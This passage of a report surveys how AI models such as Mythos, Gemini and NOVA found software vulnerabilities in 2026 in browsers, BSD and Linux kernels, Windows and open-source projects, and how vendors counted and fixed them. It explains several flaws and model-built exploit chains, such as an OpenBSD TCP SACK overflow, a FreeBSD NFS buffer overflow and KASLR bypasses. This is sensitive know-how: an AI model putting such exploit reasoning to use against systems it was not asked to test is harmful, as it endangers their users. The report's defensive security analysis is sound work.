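In this invented example, code that grants access to trusted requests would now grant it to every request. In recent years, several researchers had reported real sandbox escapes that altered prototypes in the parent process. Mozilla changed Firefox to freeze these prototypes by default instead of fixing each case separately. Nothing can alter a frozen prototype, so the second line of the example would have no effect.

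The model found no sandbox escapes of this kind, although the harness logs contain many attempts, which failed because the prototypes were frozen. Freezing them also protected Firefox from similar flaws that nobody had found, whereas an ordinary fix removes only the reported flaw. Freezing prototypes blocks only this route, though, and the model found several other ways out of the sandbox.

### Chrome and Safari

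Google built a similar harness for Chrome in early 2026, using its own Gemini models. One of the first bugs it found was a sandbox escape that had been in the code for more than 13 years and could let an attacker read files on the user's computer. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined.

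Google's harness for scanning Chrome gives the models the browser's past CVEs and its full code history. Developers also write notes on which data each component may trust, and a second AI agent uses these notes to criticise the first agent's findings. Google runs the models over the same code several times, partly because a model can give different results on each run. A single scan that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a file has no bugs, even with a fixed model and harness.

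Google itself found 371 of the 429 flaws fixed in the first release of Chrome 149, according to Particle.news' *Chrome 149 Patches 429 Vulnerabilities in Single Update*. By the end of July 2026, it had fixed more than 1,800 Chrome flaws that year (SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace*). By early September, it knew of attacks on only seven Chrome flaws in 2026.

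Google and Mozilla seem to disagree about what fuzzing is still good for. Google finds it especially effective for flaws that arise from interactions between distant parts of Chrome. Yet one of the AI discoveries Mozilla has highlighted is a 15-year-old flaw that appears only when unusual conditions coincide in distant parts of Firefox. Both companies could be right if fuzzing and AI each find some of these flaws and miss others, but neither company has published how much the findings from the two methods overlap.

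Outsiders also keep finding serious flaws in Chrome with AI. Cubbins (2026), in *Google ships fresh Chrome update to fix 247 security flaws*, credits Claude and OpenAI's Codex with finding critical memory flaws that Google fixed in October. In November, Arntz (2026) described another release in *Chrome patches six critical flaws, two found with AI's help*. PCQuest's *Chrome patches 229 security flaws* reports that an update on 1 December fixed 21 critical flaws, ten of which an Anthropic researcher had reported. Google has not said that Claude found all ten. Google had been running its own harness for most of the year, so the Anthropic reports suggest that Google was missing critical flaws that others could find.

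Much less information is available about Safari. Apple had early access to Mythos, but it does not appear to have published a count of the flaws that AI has found in its browser. A short list of CVEs would not prove that Safari had few flaws because, as Mozilla points out, some browser makers do not assign CVEs to flaws that their own staff discover.

### Whether the fixes are running out

In April, Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, wrote that the browser's defects are finite and that defenders can "finally find them all". Two weeks later, Mozilla's engineers were more cautious, saying they had not yet found every defect. A lasting fall in the number of fixes would support Holley's claim.

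Mozilla's newsletters for the second and third quarters of 2026 give no monthly totals to compare with April's 423. Counting CVEs doesn't help, because Mozilla now gives each memory-safety flaw its staff find a separate entry instead of grouping them. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security.

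Entry counts can be misleading because one entry may cover several flaws. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, has 167 entries, according to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi*. That is about four times the 41 entries for Firefox 150, but the number of individual flaws fell from about 354 to 167. Mozilla also went from releasing a new version about once a month in spring to once every two weeks by October. Adjusted for that, the rate was about 82 flaws a week for Firefox 150 and 84 for Firefox 159. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the smaller updates in between, but it gives no sign of a large fall over those six months.

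Mozilla's team reported 102 of the 167 flaws, OpenAI 41 and independent researchers 24. All of OpenAI's were high severity, but none was a sandbox escape. Mozilla found 12 of the 13 sandbox escapes, perhaps because it had designed its harness with them in mind.

The mix of flaws also differs from curl's. In Firefox 159, 97 of the 167 flaws were use-after-free errors, whereas most of the flaws AISLE found in curl in 2026 before its audit were logic flaws. Scripts can create and destroy objects in almost any order, which makes it hard for a browser to track which memory is still in use. The difference may also reflect how Mozilla searched, since its harness is best at confirming flaws that trigger a memory checker.

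For Chrome, a longer series of counts is available.

| Chrome release | Date in 2026 | Security fixes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 5 June | 429 | Particle.news |
| Latest release in late July | July | 370 | SecurityWeek |
| 153 | 8 September | 230 | Help Net Security |
| 155 | Early October | 247 | Cubbins |
| 158 | Mid-November | 204 | Arntz |
| Update to 158 | 1 December | 229 | PCQuest |

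The number of fixes per release has roughly halved, but Google has also sped up its releases. New versions came out about every three and a half weeks from June to early September, and every two weeks since then. Chrome 149 had about 126 fixes a week, Chrome 155 had 124 and Chrome 158 had 102. These rates exclude the updates between versions, and the update on 1 December had more fixes than the release it updated. As with Firefox, there is no clear decline yet.

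Some of the flaws behind this steady rate may come from new code. Google's AI tools also check each proposed change to Chrome, and in May they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities before release. Google was fixing hundreds in each version at the time, so unless the tools missed most of the new flaws, many of those it fixed must have been older.

Fixes also lag behind discoveries. The August release notes for Chrome 152 list 327 security fixes, including one for a critical flaw that an outside researcher reported on 27 March (Google (2026)). With delays of up to five months, the number of fixes could stay high for some time after searchers begin to find fewer flaws.

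## AI scans of operating systems and databases

OpenBSD is large but well audited. Its source tree is more than a hundred times the size of curl's, and its developers have reread old code for security flaws since the 1990s. Up to 2020, it had far fewer known flaws per line than Firefox. It is therefore a good test of how many flaws an AI model can still find in a large system after careful review.

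### OpenBSD's 27-year-old flaw

In early 2026, Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos on OpenBSD about a thousand times, with the same simple harness they used on FFmpeg. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answers over TCP, the protocol that most internet programs use to send data reliably.

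TCP numbers every byte, so the receiver can confirm what has arrived. In 1996 an addition to the standard, called SACK, let the receiver also confirm stretches of data that arrived after a gap, so that the sender repeats only the missing part. OpenBSD adopted it in 1998. The sending machine keeps a list of the gaps and updates it with each confirmation. The code that did this contained two mistakes:

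- It checked that the end of a confirmed stretch was plausible but did not check the start. This was normally harmless, because confirming a stretch that starts too early has the same effect as confirming one that starts in the right place.
- If one confirmation closed the only gap on the list and also revealed a new gap, the code tried to attach the new gap to an entry it had just deleted, and the machine crashed. This seemed impossible, because the stretch would have to start no later than the old gap and also after everything confirmed so far.

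Integer overflow made it possible. An overflow happens when the result of a calculation does not fit in the space the program allows for it. TCP sequence numbers have 32 bits and start again from zero after about 4.3 billion, so OpenBSD determined which of two came first by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign of the result. This works as long as the numbers are fairly close together.

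On a circle of 100 numbers, the same rule would treat one number as later than another if it is fewer than 50 steps ahead. Then 75 is 45 steps ahead of 30, and 20 is 45 steps ahead of 75, so 75 is both later than 30 and earlier than 20. Because nothing checked the start of the stretch, an attacker could choose a number on the far side of the circle and make both halves of the "impossible" condition true.

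A reviewer who noticed either mistake could reasonably have dismissed it. To trigger the flaw, a fuzzer would have needed a connection with a single open gap and, at the same time, a start value about two billion away from any normal one. The probabilities of such conditions multiply, so the combination is rare enough that a flaw can survive decades of searching, even in code that every connection uses.

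Up to 2020, OpenBSD averaged about 12 known flaws a year. If the project patches even 36 of the findings, roughly a month of scanning will have matched three years of earlier discoveries. However, Carlini and colleagues do not say how many findings OpenBSD confirmed or how severe the rest were. The run that found the TCP flaw cost less than $50, but they point out that nobody could have known in advance which of the thousand runs would succeed. A more realistic price is $500 per finding, which is the cost of all the runs divided by about 40 findings.

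The worst flaw Mythos found in a thousand runs on OpenBSD would let an attacker cause a crash but not take control. That is a fairly good result for the developers, although nobody knows what share of OpenBSD's remaining flaws Mythos can detect.

### FreeBSD's file server

With the same harness, Mythos found a more serious flaw in FreeBSD, a related system. The flaw was 17 years old and was in the part of the kernel that shares files over a network (NFS). It let anyone who could reach the file server take complete control of the machine without logging in.

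The bug was an ordinary buffer overflow. While checking a login message, the kernel copied part of it into a buffer with 96 bytes of free space, but the only length check allowed up to 400 bytes. An attacker could therefore write up to 304 bytes past the end of the buffer.

Compilers usually add a guard value that exposes this kind of overflow before it does harm. FreeBSD's settings added the guard only to functions that contain arrays of characters, and the programmer had declared this buffer as an array of integers. FreeBSD also loads its kernel at the same memory address every time, which makes the addresses an attacker needs easier to predict. Carlini and colleagues say they might have assumed from reading the code that the guard would stop an attack, and that they learned otherwise only by trying to build one. A severity rating based only on reading the code can therefore be too low.

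This flaw was much easier to recognise than OpenBSD's. It probably lasted because reviewers skipped the file, thinking, in the team's words, "obviously someone would have checked that before." Mythos scanned hundreds of files in a few hours without skipping any for that reason. An AI tool can therefore add to earlier reviews by checking every file, even if it is no better than a good reviewer at finding flaws in each one.

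The blog flyingpenguin disputes that Mythos found the FreeBSD flaw. FreeBSD's advisory of 26 March credits Nicholas Carlini "using Claude" without naming a model. FreeBSD fixed the flaw, and another group published an attack on it, before Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April. But Anthropic had been testing Mythos for about a month before the announcement, so Mythos could still have found the flaw. If an earlier model found it, the discovery is weaker evidence of progress between models, but FreeBSD's reviewers still missed the flaw for 17 years.

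The published attack came from Calif, a security firm that then offered to help FreeBSD's developers. Calif's *An AI audit of FreeBSD* reports 15 flaws, all in the kernel. Three let a remote attacker run code, and five let an ordinary user take control of the machine. Another let a program escape from bhyve, which runs virtual machines on FreeBSD. The rest leaked the contents of memory or caused crashes.

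The 15 flaws that Calif reported are only some of those its AI found, because the firm sends maintainers only the ones it believes are high or critical. The count also depends on where Calif looked, since FreeBSD's team told it which areas to concentrate on. The number of exploitable flaws also varies between versions of the same system. One of the 15, a one-character error in a size calculation, is in FreeBSD 14.3, 14.4 and 15.0 but is exploitable only in 14.4.

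In August, Calif described three ways to take over a FreeBSD kernel remotely without logging in, all through one network port. FreeBSD had decided to document the flaws instead of fixing them. They may be the three remote flaws that Calif had found in a rarely used module during the audit. Known flaws like these no longer count toward the remaining density defined earlier, but an attacker can still use them on a machine that runs the module.

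Auditors had already searched some of this code. The FreeBSD Foundation (2024) described an audit of bhyve and of Capsicum, FreeBSD's system for sandboxing programs. The audit led to fixes in several components that sandboxed programs can reach, and to two advisories for one of them, a library called libnv. According to the forum thread *Two more FreeBSD security fixes out of Anthropic Claude*, AISLE's AI search found another overflow in libnv in 2026, and two flaws in the program that obtains a machine's network address. Calif's bhyve escape came in the same year. The auditors missed these flaws unless developers added them after 2024.

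Writing such software in a memory-safe language reduces the risk but does not remove it. A program that runs virtual machines has to handle raw memory to communicate with the hardware, so its programmers switch off the language's protection in marked places. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos found a memory-safety flaw in one of those places, in a product they do not name. A malicious virtual machine could use the flaw to crash the host, but Mythos did not manage to build an exploit that takes over the host.

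### Linux's layered defences

Anthropic's team also scanned Linux several thousand times. Mythos found flaws that let an attacker write to memory they should not be able to change, and a remote attacker could trigger many of them. But Mythos could not turn any of these into a working remote attack, which the team attributes to the kernel's layered defences.

One of those defences, KASLR, loads the kernel at a random memory address, so an attacker who can overwrite memory also needs a flaw that reveals where things are. In nearly a dozen cases, Mythos combined two, three or four flaws to give someone with an ordinary account full control of the machine. It also found a way around KASLR that involves no memory error, because the kernel is designed to give one of its own addresses to ordinary programs.

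Layered defences change which fixes matter most. Suppose every attack needs one flaw that lets the attacker read kernel memory and another that lets the attacker write to it, and attackers know five read flaws and 50 write flaws. Fixing all five read flaws would block every attack. Fixing 45 of the write flaws would remove nine times as many flaws but leave attackers with five of each kind, which they could combine in 25 ways.

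The failed remote attacks offer only limited reassurance. Carlini and colleagues expect defences that work by making attacks tedious to become weaker, because a model can get through the tedious steps quickly. They expect hard barriers to last better, and they include KASLR among these even though Mythos sometimes bypassed it.

### What a Linux CVE counts

The number of Linux CVEs rose sharply in 2026. Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026) reports that the number fixed in each release rose from around 500 to close to 2,000 by late summer. it-daily's *Linux Kernel Approaches 2,000 Reported Vulnerabilities per Version* (2026) gives more than 1,000 for version 7.0 and 1,500 for version 7.2. Both describe a chart by Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains Linux's stable releases and belongs to the team that assigns its CVEs.

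These figures are hard to compare with those of other projects. The Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* page describes the CVE assignment team as "overly cautious" because almost any kernel bug might threaten security, often in ways that aren't apparent when the bug is fixed. Most fixes still don't get a CVE, though the page has led some people to think they do. *How kernel CVE numbers are assigned* (Jones, 2024), written by a team member, reports that 863 of the 16,514 changes to the stable kernels between versions 6.7.1 and 6.8.9, or about 5 per cent, received one.

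In the early months, all three members of the team read every change and voted on it. A change got a CVE if all three voted in favour, and a second review if two did. They looked for problems such as buffer overflows, crashes and data leaks, but did not try to judge severity. Jones argues that nobody can judge severity for a program with so many uses, since a flaw that nobody can reach on one machine may be easy to exploit on another. curl's team, by contrast, rejects many reports because the problem would harm hardly anyone.

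The rules also distort the count in other ways. The team normally assigns CVEs to fixes rather than flaws, so a flaw that takes several changes to repair can have several entries. Mozilla did roughly the opposite when it put 154 bugs under one entry. Flaws without a fix normally have no CVE, so the total doesn't include a backlog of unfixed reports.

CVE publication dates may not reflect when vulnerabilities were found. On one Sunday in July, the team published more than 400 CVEs. Greg KH (2026), in *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, explained that the CVEs had been waiting for weeks because he had spent six weeks at conferences and on holiday. A daily plot of CVEs would show a spike that Sunday even though discoveries had not surged.

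He also described how to find the CVEs that matter to a particular machine by comparing the files each fix changes with the files used to build that machine's kernel. On a normal system, this leaves about 10 per cent of the CVEs. An administrator left with 200 out of 2,000 still has to decide which of them an attacker could use.

Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos 100 known memory-safety flaws in Linux from 2024 and 2025. It selected 40 as possibly exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to build attacks on those worked. Someone with an account on the machine could therefore exploit at least a fifth of the 100 flaws. The share for all kernel CVEs is probably lower, because memory-safety flaws are more dangerous than most. The two attacks that the team published also need a network permission that well-protected machines deny to ordinary users.

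### The rise in reports to Linux

Reports to the Linux kernel's private security list rose from two or three a week two years ago to between five and ten a day in 2026, according to TechSpot (2026). Using the midpoints of those ranges, that is about a 20-fold rise, compared with a fourfold rise in CVEs per release. Duplicates explain part of the difference. In May, Linux creator Linus Torvalds called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" because so many people were finding the same flaws with the same tools. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* also quotes a warning in the kernel's new documentation that several researchers often find the same flaw on the same day.

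Kroah-Hartman, posting as greg (2026), had already written in April that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Others in the discussion argued that developers should treat any flaw found by an AI model as already public. In the 2017 study of browser and Android flaws, most were reported only once, even over much longer periods. Duplicate reports of Linux flaws therefore seem to have become more common, though the maintainers give no rate to compare.

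Some reports are wrong. Kroah-Hartman, in *LLMs and the kernel security process*, estimates that even the best models are wrong a quarter of the time. The security team now asks people to also send reports to the maintainers of the affected code and to include a first attempt at a fix. According to the description of Kroah-Hartman's talk, the networking code is receiving the most reports, perhaps because researchers concentrate on code that a remote attacker might reach.

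The fixes have changed the kernel's development. Linux 7.3, released on 18 October, contained 18,765 changes by 3,021 developers, both records. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) says in *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage* that new features were not the reason. In Phoronix's *Linux 7.3-rc6 Released*, Torvalds describes a new "AI normal", with many small fixes to error-handling code. This code runs only when something goes wrong, so ordinary use and testing rarely reach it.

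He also says that about half the changed lines in a typical week of fixes are in drivers. Drivers make up more than half of Linux's code, so by this rough measure developers don't fix them more heavily than the rest. Old drivers still account for many CVEs that affect few people. In 2026 maintainers deleted a batch of these drivers along with the code for ISDN, an outdated way to send data over telephone lines, which removed the source of dozens of CVEs.

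Most of the newly discovered flaws seem to be old. In a conversation with Stenberg, who posts as bagder (2026), Kroah-Hartman said that Linux was "fixing lots of old debt" and that developers were not adding more faulty code than before. According to gregkh, release 5.15, from 2021, introduced the most CVEs. Another participant recalled that the release with the most CVEs had added support for NTFS, the Windows filesystem. That would fit the earlier finding that many kernel flaws arrive with entirely new features. As in the OpenBSD study, the newest releases may look safer than they are.

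Stenberg remarked in the same conversation that Linux has about 200 times as much code as curl but not 200 times as many CVEs. Counts for single releases are consistent with this. A Linux release with 2,000 CVEs fixes about 62 per million lines, while curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities in its June release and 22 in October, or about 102 and 125 per million. Linux's rate would be even lower under curl's stricter rules. The lower rate does not mean that Linux has fewer flaws left per line, because researchers can run all of curl on a laptop but need particular hardware, or an accurate emulation of it, to test many of Linux's drivers.

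In July, Kroah-Hartman wrote that the number of flaws found by AI was still rising and that dealing with them would take at least 18 months.

### Windows, Apple and compiled code

Microsoft and Apple keep much of their operating systems' source code private. Outsiders get compiled programs, which contain processor instructions without the programmers' comments and usually without the names of functions and variables. Reading such code takes time and skill, so closed systems have had some protection from casual searches for vulnerabilities.

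Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos can do much of the work of finding flaws in compiled programs. The model first reconstructs plausible source code from the compiled program. The researchers then give it both versions and tell it to look for flaws in the reconstruction and check them against the original. They report that this produced attacks that crash servers remotely, take over smartphones through their built-in software, and give an ordinary user full control of desktop operating systems.

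In April no outsider could check these claims, because the makers had not yet fixed any of the flaws. Anthropic published a digital fingerprint of some of the reports and promised to release the reports later. A fingerprint can prove that a report existed at the time and hasn't been changed since, but not that the flaw is serious. If the claims are true, closed code fits the case described earlier, in which a much faster tool arrives after years of slow searching and whoever uses it first can expect to find many flaws quickly.

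Microsoft has the Windows source code and does not need to reconstruct it. In July it began using an AI scanner called MDASH across Windows (Endicott, 2026, *Microsoft is using AI to find Windows vulnerabilities before attackers do*). MDASH uses more than 100 AI agents to find and check suspected flaws, and engineers review the fixes that AI models write (Punto Informatico, *Windows 11*). Microsoft's monthly vulnerability totals then set new records.

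| Microsoft's monthly update | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws fixed in all products | 974 | 1,411 |
| In Windows | 723 | 1,102 |
| In Office | 111 | 134 |
| Rated critical | 114 | 70 |
| Already under attack | 2 | 1 |

The September figures are from TechRadar's *Microsoft September 2026 Patch Tuesday fixes nearly a thousand flaws* (2026). The October figures for Windows and Office are from Cybernews' *Microsoft fixes 1,400+ vulnerabilities in October, exceeding 2025’s annual total* (2026), and the other October figures are from Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (2026). Outlets count slightly differently. For example, Cybernews reports 1,413 flaws for October, 78 of them critical.

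By October, Microsoft had fixed about 4,170 flaws in 2026, compared with 1,139 in all of 2025. In October alone, it fixed nearly 17 times as many Windows flaws as the 66 that the US database had listed for Windows Vista by April 2009, more than two years after Vista's release. Windows has changed a great deal since then, but this many flaws cannot all be recent unless Microsoft's programmers now make far more mistakes than they used to.

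The number of critical flaws fell by more than a third between September and October while the total rose by almost half. The scanner may have found many of the worst flaws early, or Microsoft may have fixed the worst ones first. Two months are too few to tell, and a few flaws in one widely used component could change the critical count.

None of these reports gives the share of flaws that AI found. The timing suggests MDASH is responsible for much of the rise, but outside researchers have AI tools too. A company's count also rises if it starts to publish flaws it used to fix quietly.

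Microsoft argues, correctly, that having more known flaws does not make Windows less secure. But users benefit only once they install the fixes. Many companies take more than a month to do so, according to Punto Informatico, and attackers can meanwhile compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that was fixed.

Comparing Windows and Linux under the same search would be more useful than the vulnerability total that Microsoft or the Linux project reports for its own system. *3 lessons from frontier AI vulnerability research* (Kim, 2026) describes work by Microsoft's FORGE Lab on both systems, so at least one laboratory has the means to make this comparison.

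The evidence on Apple's systems is much weaker than on Windows. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) says Apple was among roughly 50 organisations with early access to Mythos, but this does not show what Apple found. Anthropic's claims about desktop systems and smartphones do not name the makers, so they cannot be tied to Apple.

### Databases behind a login

PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB, Oracle Database and MongoDB are client-server databases. A server program holds the data, and other programs connect to it, log in and send it queries. (SQLite, in which Google's AI agent found two flaws, works differently, because it runs inside another program and has no login of its own.)

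There is much less evidence on AI scans of database servers than on scans of browsers. Microsoft's October update fixed flaws in its SQL products, but Cybernews includes them in a count of "dozens" that also covers several other products, and it does not say which ones AI found. It is therefore unclear whether AI tools find flaws in large databases as often as in Firefox. The available conclusions rest mainly on how people use and attack these programs.

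Anyone who can connect to a database server can reach the code that opens the connection and checks the password. The code that interprets queries, plans how to answer them and runs built-in functions mostly handles commands from users who have already logged in. Many owners also keep the server on a private network that only their own applications can reach, whereas a browser runs code from strangers every time someone visits a website.

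This probably affects where people search. Suppose 5 per cent of a million-line server runs before login, and outside researchers spend half their time on that part because its flaws are worth more. Those 50,000 lines get 19 times as much attention per line as the rest. A tool that reads every file should find most of its new flaws in the other 950,000 lines, which fewer people have examined, though the flaws there are less dangerous on average.

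CVSS, the usual formula for rating severity, lowers a flaw's score only a little if an attacker must log in to exploit it. In version 3.1, a flaw that gives an attacker full control of a server over the network scores 9.8 if no login is needed, 8.8 if any ordinary account is enough and 7.2 if the attacker must already be an administrator. The base score doesn't consider whether a server is on a private network, so a company that keeps its database off the internet may face much less risk than the score indicates.

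But a login is a weak barrier in two common situations. First, a website may pass a visitor's text to its database without separating it from the surrounding command, a mistake known as SQL injection. The visitor can then send commands through the website's own account. Second, cloud companies rent databases to anyone who pays and give each customer a valid login. If customers share a server, a flaw that lets one of them escape the database's limits can expose everyone else's data.

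Databases also depend heavily on rules about who may read or change what. If a query returns rows the user has no permission to see, the server has a logic flaw of a kind that fuzzers usually miss. An AI model can compare the code with the permissions it is supposed to enforce, and Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos does this reliably in other kinds of software. But no tool as simple as a memory checker can confirm such a flaw, so developers would have to spend more time judging each report.

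PostgreSQL's history gives some reason to expect that it still contains old flaws. The flaws people found in it up to the early 2020s had lasted 6.4 years on average, longer than those in Linux or Firefox. An AI scan that recorded the age and location of every confirmed flaw would help show whether flaws lasted this long mainly because searching was limited or because the code changed slowly.

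## AI scans across many projects at once

The scans of curl, Firefox and OpenBSD used different models, harnesses and budgets, so the differences in what they found may have little to do with the code. Running the same search on many programs would allow a fairer comparison. Several groups have done roughly this, although some changed the model or the amount of effort partway through.

### Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 projects

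In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to the Mythos model to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects that much of the internet depends on. By 22 May, Mythos had produced 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that the model records before anyone checks it.

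Six outside security firms, with a little help from Anthropic's staff, checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged that 1,587 (90.6 per cent) were real and that 1,094 (62.4 per cent) deserved a high or critical rating. Anthropic then applied the second rate to all 6,202:

- 6,202 × 0.624 ≈ 3,870

Anthropic's projection of "nearly 3,900" serious flaws assumes that the 4,450 unchecked candidates will keep a high or critical rating as often as the checked ones did. The rate may be lower, because Anthropic sends the most severe findings to reviewers first. If only 40 per cent of the unchecked candidates kept that rating, the total would be about 2,900.

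The projection also leaves out the 16,817 candidates that Mythos rated medium or low. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* (2026) puts the total reviewed by then at 1,900, so reviewers had checked only about 150 of this larger group. Some of the rest are probably more severe than Mythos rated them. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) shows that by November the firms had assessed 438 findings that its Claude models rated medium or low, and had raised 38 of them to high or critical.

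The firms count a finding as real even if somebody has already reported it, or if the maintainers are unlikely to fix it because attackers can't normally reach the code. Maintainers also give lower severity ratings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. (Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that tracks which vulnerabilities attackers use.)

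The outside firms seem to agree with Claude's severity ratings much more often than they did in May. In November they also rated as high or critical 96 per cent of the findings that Claude had rated that way, up from 69 per cent of the real findings in May. Claude's ratings may have improved, but the November comparison covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Anthropic gives priority to serious findings, so the comparison probably leaves out many that the firms downgraded.

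### Later totals

The dashboard's totals grew quickly over the next five months. The May figures below come from The Decoder, except for the number of projects, which greg quoted from the dashboard at the time.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
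| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reports that maintainers answered | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share judged real rose from 91 to 94 per cent. The totals combine results from several Claude models, so they do not measure what any one model can find.

Some flaws are also counted more than once. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report. Of its 7,349 entries, 1,654 duplicated another of Anthropic's own findings and 419 had been withdrawn, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). If duplicates were as common among all 37,966 candidates, about 29,400 distinct candidates would remain, before subtracting any false alarms. Garrity argues that the duplicates cast doubt on the 94 per cent rate. The rate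 can still be right, because a duplicate report can still describe a real flaw, but it cannot be used to count distinct flaws.

### One test on code that fuzzers had searched

Totals are also a poor way to compare models. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source code by February. People had validated all of these, whereas most of the 23,019 from Mythos were unchecked.

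Carlini and colleagues describe a better comparison, in which only the model changes. It uses about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software. These projects have roughly 7,000 entry points, places where a test can feed data into the program. Each model got one run at each entry point, and the team graded the worst crash from that run on a scale from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program does next.

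| Model | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tiers 3 and 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | 150–175 at tier 1, about 100 at tier 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 595 in total | A handful | 10 |

The published figures group the two lowest tiers differently for Mythos and for the older models. If the tier 2 crashes are additional to those at tier 1, each older model caused 250 to 275 crashes, and Mythos caused 2.2 to 2.4 times as many. But the 150 to 175 tier 1 crashes may already include those at tier 2, since a run that reaches tier 2 has arguably reached tier 1 as well. In that case, Mythos caused 3.4 to 4 times as many.

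Google's service had already fuzzed these projects, and by August 2023 it had helped developers fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. The crashes therefore came mostly from flaws that fuzzing had missed or that developers had added recently. Even Mythos caused a crash at fewer than one entry point in ten. The 595 is not a count of vulnerabilities, because some crashes don't affect security and two entry points can lead to the same flaw. The test also could not detect logic flaws that don't cause a crash.

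### NOVA's 14,090 findings

Palo Alto Networks, a security company, scanned nearly four times as many projects with NOVA, a system that combines several AI models. *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst*, by the company's research group Unit 42, reports 14,090 vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects after two months. NOVA reads a project's history and code, builds a test attack for each suspected flaw, and replays it in a clean environment. Unit 42 calls the flaws that pass this test "confirmed", but maintainers may still reject some of them.

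| Language | Projects | Findings | Findings per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 1,636 | 3,281 | 2 |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 2,197 | 2,836 | 1.3 |
| PHP | 17 | 2,740 | 161 |
| C and C++ | 39 | 1,925 | 49 |
| Java | 14 | 1,784 | 127 |
| Ruby, Python and others | 12 | 1,524 | 127 |

The 82 projects in the last four rows are 2 per cent of the sample but account for 57 per cent of the findings. Unit 42 explains that the PHP, Java and C groups include many large web platforms and servers, while Go and JavaScript projects are often small packages. The averages therefore don't show that PHP code has more flaws per line.

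The number of separate flaws may also be well below 14,090. Unit 42 found 4,141 cases in which an application could reach a flaw in another package it used, but does not make clear whether the total includes these cases. If it does, there are fewer than 10,000 separate flaws.

Only 4 per cent of NOVA's findings were memory or calculation errors, or 8 per cent if flaws that exhaust a program's resources are included. Unit 42 contrasts this with fuzzing and stresses that the other 92 per cent were mostly logic errors, such as missing permission checks. The choice of projects explains much of the difference, because only 39 were in C or C++ and the other languages mostly manage memory automatically. In the C and C++ projects, memory and resource errors still dominated.

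Unit 42 matched only 85 of the 14,090 flaws to public records, and most of those records appeared two to eight weeks after NOVA found the flaws. The true overlap with other people's searches is probably larger, since Anthropic alone had thousands of unpublished findings. The 85 matches are therefore no basis for a capture-recapture estimate.

A smaller test gives better evidence about what each model misses. Unit 42 ran several models on the same 14 projects. The most productive model found 235 flaws, including 185 that no other model found. The least productive found 139, including 93 that no other model found. The models therefore found at least 328 different flaws in total (235 + 93), and the most productive one missed more than a quarter of the total.

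The models mostly agreed on small packages but differed more on large programs. A single model may therefore find a smaller share of the flaws in large programs than in small packages, in which case its results would understate how many flaws large programs have.

### Finding code that fuzzers had not reached

The FuzzingBrain team, which came fourth in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, later ran its system on other open-source software. By February 2026 it had reported 62 flaws in 26 projects. Maintainers had confirmed 43 and fixed 36.

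FuzzingBrain uses a language model mainly to prepare the search. The model picks out functions that handle risky data and writes small programs that pass generated inputs to them. An ordinary fuzzer then runs on each target, typically for 20 hours or more. Fuzzing could therefore have found many of these flaws earlier, but nobody had connected a fuzzer to those parts of the code.

For example, simdutf, a library that converts text between formats, had a buffer overflow in a function with "safe" in its name. Most of the team's findings were in parsers, the code that interprets files and messages. The team found six flaws in the printing system CUPS, five in the Bluetooth software BlueZ, and one in curl that could put the wrong login on a reused connection. The average of 2.4 flaws per project is probably higher than a random sample would give, because the team chose projects partly for gaps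 in their fuzzing.

### Code that outsiders had not reviewed

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs when it ran Mythos on its most important systems, and rated 400 of them high or critical severity. Its team considered the false alarm rate lower than that of human testers. Much of this code is presumably private, so volunteers and bounty hunters could not have searched it as they have searched curl.

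Even so, the 2,000 bugs are weak evidence that private code has more flaws per line than open-source code. Anthropic's open-source scan produced about 23 candidates per project, but one company's systems may contain as much code as hundreds of small projects. Neither Cloudflare nor Anthropic has published a line count. Mythos also found 271 flaws in Firefox, whose code is public.

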